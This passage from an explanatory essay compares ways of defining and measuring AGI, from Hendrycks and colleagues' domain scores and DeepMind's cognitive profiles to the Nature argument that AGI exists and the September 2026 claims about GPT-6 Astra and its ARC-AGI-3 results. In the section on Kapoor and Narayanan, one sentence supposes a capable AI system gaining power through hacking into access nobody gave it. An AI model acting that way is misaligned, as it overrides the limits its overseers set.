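| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
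| Long-term memory storage | Recall an ending read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's ten points are divided among its narrow abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) two each, and planning and adaptation one each. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, for a total of seven. The test of adaptation is a card-sorting task in which the player has to infer the rule from being told only "right" or "wrong".

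GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with 19 of those points coming from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories. A developer can partly hide this weakness by having a model reread a huge amount of earlier text each time it responds, or by connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality, because the model still hasn't learned anything lasting from its experience.

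These scores are out of date. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but nobody appears to have published a score for any 2026 model. In August 2026 their project website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the scores from the original paper. The 57% figure therefore does not indicate how GPT-6 Astra would score.

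### Averages, minimums and pass marks

The total score in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is the mean of the ten domain scores, with each domain on a scale from 0 to 100%. Suppose a system is perfect in nine domains but scores zero in long-term memory storage, so that an office using it would have to tell it every morning who the clients were. Its total would be 90%, but it would score 0% if the total were its lowest domain score. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss almost the same case and say that such a system would have a form of amnesia.

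A different system might score 80% in every domain, with no great strengths and no gaps. Which of the two is AGI depends on the rule:

| Rule for declaring AGI | Nine domains at 100%, memory storage at 0% | All ten domains at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 85% | AGI | Not AGI |
| At least 75% in every domain | Not AGI | AGI |
| Average of 100% | Not AGI | Not AGI |

The last row shows the published rule, which sets the pass mark at 100%. At that level, the average and the minimum give the same result, because a system can only average 100% by scoring 100% everywhere. There is a good reason to lower the pass mark, though. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. Plenty of well-educated adults have forgotten their calculus or can't keep a beat.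 A pass mark they could meet would have to be below 100%, and then the choice between average and minimum could decide whether a system counts as AGI.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise between the two, using a family of averages that mathematicians call generalised means. For *n* domain scores *s*, the formula is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

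Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores reduce the result more. The result becomes the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at −1, and it approaches the minimum as *p* falls without limit. Fourati's final score averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one percentage point higher than the one Hendrycks and colleagues now give. The system with nine perfect domains and no memory storage would score about 38%.

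The idea is reasonable, since failures in memory or reasoning can limit everything else a system does, but the scores depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks, which makes GPT-5's geometric mean 16%. With one trillionth, it would be about 4%. Nobody can measure a model's memory precisely enough to justify either constant, so the choice is arbitrary, yet it largely determines the 16% and partly determines the 24%.

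Fourati also points out that versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because there is no particular reason to expect matching percentages from two tests with different scales.

The choice of mean also affects how much a developer gains by fixing a weakness. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% in memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. A company with a financial stake in the geometric mean would therefore have reason to assign engineers to its model's weakest areas.

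The same problem occurs within individual domains. GPT-5 got six out of ten for hearing, with full marks for recognising speech, partial marks for its voice and none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. It would fail the domain under a rule that required a minimum score for every narrow ability. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a single total can mislead and recommend publishing the full profile with it. That is good advice for research, but a contract or a bet needs a yes-or-no answer, so somebody still has to choose a rule for getting that answer from the profile.

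### Objections to the score

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% for speed gets nine points even if it can't retain anything from one session to the next, and Reynolds doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they chose equal weights to favour breadth, and acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. Different weights can produce very different scores. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) bases its measure of generality on the same psychological theory, but gives half the marks to sensing and movement. A system with a perfect mind and no body would score 50% on that measure, but could score 100% on the one from Hendrycks and colleagues.

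Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* counts six physical or sensory abilities that they drop from a standard list of 16. There is a good argument for this, since a person who becomes paralysed doesn't lose their general intelligence. But the argument also applies to sight and hearing, which they do include, with ten points each. A blind mathematician would fall well short of 100%, and if that seems wrong, it's not obvious why the same scoring would be right for a machine.

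A more basic worry is that psychologists designed these tests for people. As Fourati notes, people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, so a short test can indicate much more than it measures. Repeating a string of digits reveals something about a person's attention but very little about a computer's. Morris and colleagues would allow such tests only after someone has checked that they are suitable for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues start from humans because they are the only existing example of general intelligence, and they test the narrow abilities directly instead of inferring them from a few results. Their method therefore doesn't rely on the correlations that are missing in machines, but it also doesn't establish that a given test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person.

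Companies can also train their models on the test questions, or on very similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase questions or write new ones, which is easy under their definition because it describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, but two honest graders can reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and say that readers can decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. Academics can accept that arrangement, but a company that stood to lose billions of dollars over a few points could not. Reynolds also objects to scoring a system after a single round of tests.

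Hendrycks himself raised another objection in March 2025, when *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that AI abilities are so uneven that there is "no clear finish line" for AGI. Seven months later, he and Schmidt co-wrote the paper that defines AGI as a score of 100%. The two positions are easier to reconcile because the earlier work is about policy. It advises governments to watch for specific dangerous abilities, namely sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. The later paper also lists dangerous types of AI separately from AGI and says that some could arrive first.

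### Google DeepMind's cognitive profile

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) argues that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with real people. Burnell, Yamamori and their colleagues work at Google DeepMind, and several of them, including Morris, also wrote the Levels of AGI paper.

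They divide cognition into their own list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list partly overlaps with the older one, but it treats social skill as a separate faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across several domains.

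To evaluate a system, testers would:

1. give it a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, and have an independent third party audit the tasks and the results
2. give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school
3. work out, for each faculty, what percentage of those people the system beats

The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, and that one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many.

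Being above the median in all ten faculties is much harder than being an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share must be larger, but most people are below the median in at least one faculty. Competent AGI is even more demanding, because nobody has half the skills it covers. A rule that requires average ability in everything may therefore be too strict if weak AGI is meant to be "about as able as an ordinary person".

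Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile would amount to AGI. They write that even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything that people can do.

Burnell and colleagues also take a different view of tools from Hendrycks and colleagues. They would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, the software around it, which is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They also recognize that a test of historical memory is pointless if the system can look up the answers online, and would decide test by test whether to allow such tools. Still, they care how well a system keeps track of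 information, not how it does so. A model that kept thorough notes and consulted them reliably might therefore do well on their memory tests. Hendrycks and colleagues could treat the same notes as a workaround and give the model no credit for storage.

So far the framework is a plan for measurement. The profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems, and its authors say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the company's announcement of the framework, launched a public competition to build the evaluations. Until someone has built them and tested both people and machines, nobody can use the framework to show whether a particular system is AGI.

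## Arguments that AGI already exists, and that it is no single threshold

In October 2025, GPT-5 was still well short of AGI on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), in which four academics from fields ranging from philosophy to machine learning argued that the leading language models had already reached AGI. They offer no scale or score, but argue that people already know how to recognise general intelligence, because they do it with each other all the time, and that current models qualify by the same standard.

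### The case that AGI is already here

They start from an informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Such a system needs breadth (ability across areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within them), but they don't say how much of either is enough. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that there is no "bright line" test and rely instead on clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

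According to Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, the four do not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like way of thinking, or superhuman ability. They argue that most of these requirements would disqualify people too. A heart surgeon who can't read music still has general intelligence. They also set aside the view that nobody, including humans, has general intelligence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun holds something close to that view, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says LeCun is "just plain incorrect".

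The argument then infers intelligence from behaviour. Suppose a new colleague sorts out a legal query, a broken spreadsheet and a crossword clue, none of which she can have seen before. People conclude that she is intelligent, without looking inside her head, because intelligence explains her performance better than luck or a crib sheet would. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. It is never proof, but each further success makes the rival explanations harder to believe. Chen and colleagues want to apply the same reasoning to machines, and say that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

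They sort their evidence into three tiers. The lowest is the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The middle tier, expert level, includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. They say that current models have reached the first two tiers and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

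The lowest tier is weaker evidence than it looks. In a study at the authors' own university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* also reports that judges took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human about 23% of the time, and GPT-4o 21%. GPT-4o can write working code, while ELIZA mostly turns the user's own words into questions, so the judges weren't responding to general ability. The argument therefore depends mostly on the expert tier.

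Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had made a bolder claim in 2023, about much weaker models. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares ChatGPT and its rivals to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for all kinds of tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that chatbots are general in a similar way, because they cover almost any topic, many kinds of task and dozens of languages, some handle images and sound, and they can pick up a new task from a description or a few examples.

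The comparison is good if AGI means only breadth. Morris and colleagues, also writing in 2023, put the same chatbots at their lowest level of AGI, "Emerging AGI". But a chatbot can be general without being at a human level. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the claim as one of many premature ones going back to the 1960s, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently thought a summer would be enough to solve computer vision.

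### Five objections to the *Nature* argument

Chen and colleagues reply to ten objections, most of them briefly. Five are worth going through, and the replies vary a lot in quality.

**Models hallucinate**, meaning they state falsehoods with confidence. Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories and biases, and are often confident about them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks errors alone disqualify a system, since no human would pass, but it doesn't address the pattern of errors. One reader on Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge is weak, while a model's mistakes are hard to predict. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe some evidence for this, a 2025 study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. When the evidence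 was thin or mixed, people often withheld firm judgement, but the models tended to answer confidently. Developers can measure and reduce overconfidence, though, so the result may not apply to later models.

**Models learn inefficiently.** A model needs vast amounts of text, while a child learns a word from a few examples. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. That's true of chess, but if the rules changed, the player who learned in a year would probably master the new game much sooner. General intelligence is partly the ability to learn new tasks like this. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so under his definition the reply doesn't answer the objection.

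**Models don't set their own goals.** The reply is that an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers, but only when asked, would still be intelligent. Will Conner, another Daily Nous reader, objects that this asserts the conclusion, because some experts think that general intelligence includes forming new goals when a situation changes. The example is still fairly persuasive. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* considers a similar case, in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to an AI system that only gives advice, and finds it hard to imagine how that system wouldn't be AGI, or very nearly. But an oracle can't be AGI under OpenAI's Charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems.

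**Models have no body.** Chen and colleagues say that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his mind. These examples counter the idea that intelligence needs working limbs, but they are less effective against the idea that a mind has to *develop* by acting on the world and seeing what happens, since Hawking grew up with a body that worked. Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks humans can do, then accuse critics of human-centred bias for mentioning some of those tasks.

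One objection is that AI models have no inner model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. If so, anyone can test for it by asking questions. Ali Hasan objects that this ignores Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers could be perfect, including those about what would happen if circumstances were different, without his understanding a word. Chen and colleagues define an inner ability by outward performance, which won't persuade someone who objects to relying on outward performance.

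### Is behaviour enough?

That complaint is the most serious one. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, accepts that people infer intelligence from behaviour but says they should use everything else they know too. A glance is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if you learned that a large industry was making convincing fakes. Similarly, he thinks it matters whether a speaker is human, and he denies that considering this is a bias. He also argues that nobody would call an enormous look-up table intelligent, even if it listed a good reply to every possible conversation.

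The table shows that good behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but Chen and colleagues never claimed that it did. No such table could exist, so it can't explain what models do. Maudlin thinks the table's size is irrelevant because his argument is about concepts. He may be right about the concept, but someone deciding whether an actual model is intelligent needs an alternative explanation that could be true.

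Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that engineers know language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, so nobody needs to invoke intelligence to explain their behaviour. Vannacci would accept AGI only on evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does. It's hard to see how any machine could meet this standard, since a machine's mechanism always accounts for what it does. Knowing how a system's parts work also doesn't settle whether the whole is intelligent. Brain cells presumably account for what people do, and if scientists ever worked out how, nobody would conclude that people aren't intelligent.

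The philosopher Edward Feser compares AI to stage magic in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. An audience knows that sleight of hand can't produce real magic, however good the trick. Feser argues that computers likewise can't produce real intelligence, because they respond to the shapes of words and not their meanings. His argument assumes that a mechanical process can't amount to understanding, which Chen and colleagues dispute.

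A more practical worry is that results in the expert tier, like scores on psychologists' tests, may be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. Even Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who argue the other side, accept this about professional exams. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to build and judge a system with the same tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes human-like behaviour in models as often brittle, with small changes to a task causing mistakes.

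The weak point in the demand for equal treatment is that an olympiad medallist can almost certainly also follow a recipe and remember yesterday's meeting, but a machine with the same medal may not be able to do either. A fair test of a machine therefore has to cover more abilities than a fair test of a human. Requiring this isn't prejudice, and it doesn't depend on settling what understanding is. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig similarly suggest improving an inadequate test instead of adding a rule about how the machine must work inside.

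### Did they lower the standard?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also published a shorter reply in *Nature*, accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition. They say that AGI meant robust, flexible competence in new situations for years, until some people replaced that meaning with success on benchmarks. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues think instead that industry leaders have raised the standard and now demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody asks of an individual human.

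Both are partly right, since people have changed the term's meaning in both directions. The claim that its meaning was stable is doubtful, because Morris and colleagues had already reviewed nine definitions in 2023. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite estimates that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in most jobs, but those estimates date from 2023 and don't measure what a 2026 model can do.

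"Almost all" human cognitive tasks is a high standard, and the evidence in the *Nature* article doesn't meet it. Success in conversation, olympiads and PhD-level problems shows that a system is broad and often excellent, which is a good reason to say that it has general intelligence in some sense. It doesn't show that the system can do almost everything else. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, points out that the article shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of C-3PO. The reply plausibly describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

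### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2025) think that very little would follow even if everyone agreed that a system was AGI. They wrote after OpenAI released its o3 model, which some commentators were already calling AGI. If AGI is so momentous, they ask, shouldn't it be obvious when somebody has built it? They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and changed the world at once. They expect the arrival of AGI to be neither obvious nor immediately world-changing.

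Their economic argument is about diffusion, the slow spread of a technology through the economy. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to produce economic benefits, because firms had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise, and governments had to change laws. On this view, a system could reach any AGI threshold without much change in the economy over the following year.

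On safety, Kapoor and Narayanan separate capability, what a system can do, from power, what people let it do. A model that can plan a company's spending is fairly harmless if it can only write memos, but much less so if it can access the company's bank account. Since people decide how much access to give, they see no level of capability at which control becomes impossible.

They also sort definitions of AGI by what they measure, and reject each kind:

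- *Effects on the world*, such as the Charter's. These depend on society as well as on the system. An AI system can't outdo a medical researcher if nobody lets it run large experiments on people, however clever it is.
- *Inner workings*, such as whether a system really understands. Nobody knows how to observe this.
- *Behaviour in tests.* Developers will aim at the tests, and a system can pass them without being much use.

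A company's declaration is therefore "not an actionable event", with no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety.

The diffusion argument is a strong warning against expecting everything to change overnight, but it is based on earlier technologies, and software can spread faster than power lines. The argument about power is weaker, because a system that is good enough at hacking could gain power by getting access that nobody gave it. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they could be wrong about AI systems that improve themselves, and they want early warning if that happens. They add that AGI could arrive well before or well after self-improvement, so watching for AGI would be a poor way to get that warning.

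For businesses, there was already a counterexample when they wrote, since a declaration of AGI could still have cut off Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. This suggests the best reply to their argument: laws, contracts and emergency plans need a trigger, whether or not anything dramatic happens at that point. A regulator can't tell companies to take extra precautions "as AI gradually gets more capable", because somebody has to say when the duty starts.

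The reply shows that people need triggers, but not that AGI should be one of them. OpenAI and Microsoft ended up using dates instead. Helen Toner, a former member of the OpenAI board that was once supposed to decide when AGI had arrived, recommends naming the specific change that matters. Her examples are fully automated AI research and AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. These are better targets for planning because it's clear why they matter. They still need a cut-off, since somebody has to decide whether research is "fully" automated if people still approve the budget.

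### Vagueness and where to draw the line

Suppose there are 1,000 varied tasks that people can do, and a series of AI systems, each able to do exactly one more of them than the last. The system that can do none is plainly not AGI. One extra task, such as folding a paper crane from instructions, surely can't turn a system that isn't AGI into one that is. But if that holds at every step, the system that can do all 1,000 isn't AGI either, which is absurd. Philosophers call this the paradox of the heap, because the same reasoning implies that no number of grains of sand makes a heap.

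Most people would say that the reasoning fails somewhere in the middle, but no fact about the systems shows where. A contract that defines AGI as doing 850 tasks draws the line by stipulation, not because the 850th task was found to be special. The systems at either end are still clear cases, so the lack of a natural line doesn't show that AGI is unreal or that every system is equally close to it, just as the paradox doesn't show that there are no heaps.

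An apparent jump in ability can hide the problem. In Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's example, small models get every answer wrong on a test of five-digit sums, and models above a certain size suddenly get most of them right. If the test includes easier sums and gives credit for each correct digit, the same models improve gradually. Sometimes, though, a jump is useful because it makes the exact threshold less important. If one model does 600 of the 1,000 tasks and its successor does 900, the first fails and the second passes at any threshold from 601 to 900, so there's no need to argue about 850.

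With AGI, people also disagree about which tasks belong on the list. Toner describes the term as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The vagueness did no harm when AGI was far off, because everyone had roughly the same direction in mind. She thinks that current systems now meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others', which has made the term unhelpful. A precise pass mark wouldn't fix this, because two people could agree on 850 and still be counting different tasks.

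Chen and colleagues call any exact threshold "inevitably arbitrary", but a threshold can be arbitrary in two ways. A voting age of 18 is arbitrary because 17 or 19 would have worked about as well. Still, a country needs some rule, age is related to maturity, and officials can check it. Giving the vote to everyone taller than 1.75 metres would be just as exact and just as easy to check, but it would be arbitrary in a much worse way, because height has nothing to do with maturity.

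A threshold for AGI can be like the voting age. If the purpose is to introduce safety measures before AI systems take over AI research, it is reasonable to apply them once the systems do half of a company's research tasks without help, and 45% or 55% would work nearly as well. Other thresholds are closer to the height rule. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mention a proposal by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman to test whether a system can quickly turn $100,000 into $1 million online. The sum is easy to check, but a system could reach it with one lucky bet, and a very capable one might fail because the market fell.

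It also matters when the threshold is set. Suppose a company's new model scores 86% on a test, and the company says AGI begins at 85%. Outsiders learn something about the model if the company set that threshold before testing, but they learn mostly about the company if it chose the threshold after seeing the score.

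## What OpenAI and Nvidia said about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and advertised it mainly for its ability to use a computer as a person would. Executives at OpenAI and Nvidia called the model AGI, or very close to it, but none of them named a threshold for AGI before or after the tests.

### The statements in order

Shortly before the launch, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" in podcast remarks quoted by Information Age. He said that declaring it would have no significance, but also that it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". He was more positive at a preview for important customers. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

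OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also vague at first. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he described AGI as "almost this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

Brockman went further at the press briefing on 3 September. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. He thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he also thought it reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. He predicted that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and said "it might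 be about this model".

Somebody then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to The New Stack's account, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), Brockman left users to decide whether Astra was AGI.

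OpenAI didn't claim AGI in writing. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses "AGI" only in the name of a test, and Business Standard also found no formal claim in the launch materials. Some press coverage was less careful, such as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

On Sunday 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Free Press Journal reports that he congratulated OpenAI, credited Nvidia's hardware and said another 400,000 Nvidia processors would come online. An earlier version of the post said OpenAI had trained Astra on 300,000 Nvidia chips. Huang deleted it and changed the number to 100,000, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

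### Earlier claims by Huang and Altman

Huang had said much the same in March. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion within the next five to 20 years. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI" (Fortune, 2026). He then pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable, so one that reached $1 billion during a brief craze would apparently count.

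Roytburg attributes this definition to Huang, but it was Fridman's. Huang accepted it in March and didn't mention it in September. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could theoretically build such a company but that this remained "a hypothetical". Nobody had shown that Astra met the definition, so it didn't support what Huang said in September.

Altman's statements about AGI have shifted back and forth. In January 2025 he wrote that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI" (Fortune, 2025). That same month, as rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly built it, he posted, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it" (Fortune, 2025). By mid-2026 he was talking about the "singularity", according to Business Standard. That term usually means a period when machines improve technology too fast for people to predict what comes next, so it isn't a claim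 that a particular system is AGI.

### Assertions, hints and declarations

| Statement | Kind |
|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | Forecast |
| Altman, January 2025: "nor have we built it" | Denial |
| Huang, March 2026: "I think we've achieved AGI" | Assertion, under Fridman's definition |
| Altman, before the launch: AGI is "sort of" here | Hint |
| Brockman, 3 September: "I do think we're there" | Assertion of a personal opinion |
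| Brockman, 3 September: "Welcome to the AGI era" | Hint |
| Huang, 6 September: "AGI has arrived" | Assertion, with no definition |

None of these is a declaration by OpenAI. "Welcome to the AGI era" comes closest, because Brockman, the company's president, said it to reporters at an official briefing. But "era" is a vague term, and Brockman had just passed up a direct invitation to make the statement formal and said he was speaking personally. OpenAI once reserved the decision to declare AGI for its nonprofit's board.

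Huang's statement is the plainest but has the least authority, since Nvidia only sold OpenAI the chips. One supporter, the head of a crypto company, called him the "most credible referee". Huang knows the industry, but he also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The most impressive evidence for these claims was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the third in ARC Prize's series of puzzle-like tests. Each puzzle is a small turn-based game with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games require only very basic knowledge, so a model can't get far by reproducing its training data.

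ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A system that finishes a level in 20 actions when the baseline is 40 has needed half as much experience of the game. The count excludes the computing the system does between actions.

This follows from François Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states his criterion for AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The word "any" makes this very strict, because a machine isn't AGI if people learn even one skill faster than it does. No finite set of games can rule out such a skill.

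In these games, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels with the more helpful of two harnesses, and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it admits that this was wrong.

### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses and at several settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts:

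| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. Suppose Astra presses a switch, sees a door slide two squares to the left, and reasons that a second press will open a path. With the standard harness, Astra loses that reasoning before its next move unless it has written the conclusion in its notes. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning and condenses older material when the record gets too long.

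Forgetting seems to have been the main obstacle. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning barely affected the score. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The best adapter run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

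OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about harnesses over GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, which scored 7.8% with the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported better results with the company's own harness. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs a standard setup without features specific to one provider. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both standard and provider-specific harnesses.

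The standard harness is better for comparing models, so the fair measure of Astra's progress over Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%. Many reports, including The Next Web's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses. The adapter seems more natural for comparing models with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

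The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. If clearing ARC-AGI-3 with help from software were enough to make a model AGI, Opus 5 could be called AGI too. But Nvidia may have designed its harness around these games, whereas OpenAI says its settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3".

When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it repeated this for Astra, saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. A system that can work out a maze with moving guards may still be very bad at calming an angry customer or deciding which of two projects to drop. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop added, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which is about right. The result removes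 a good reason for denying that Astra is AGI, but leaves most human skills untested.

### Evidence from other tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. OpenAI published all three scores in its launch post, though Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* presents the 0.3-point difference between Astra and Sol as contradicting OpenAI's results.

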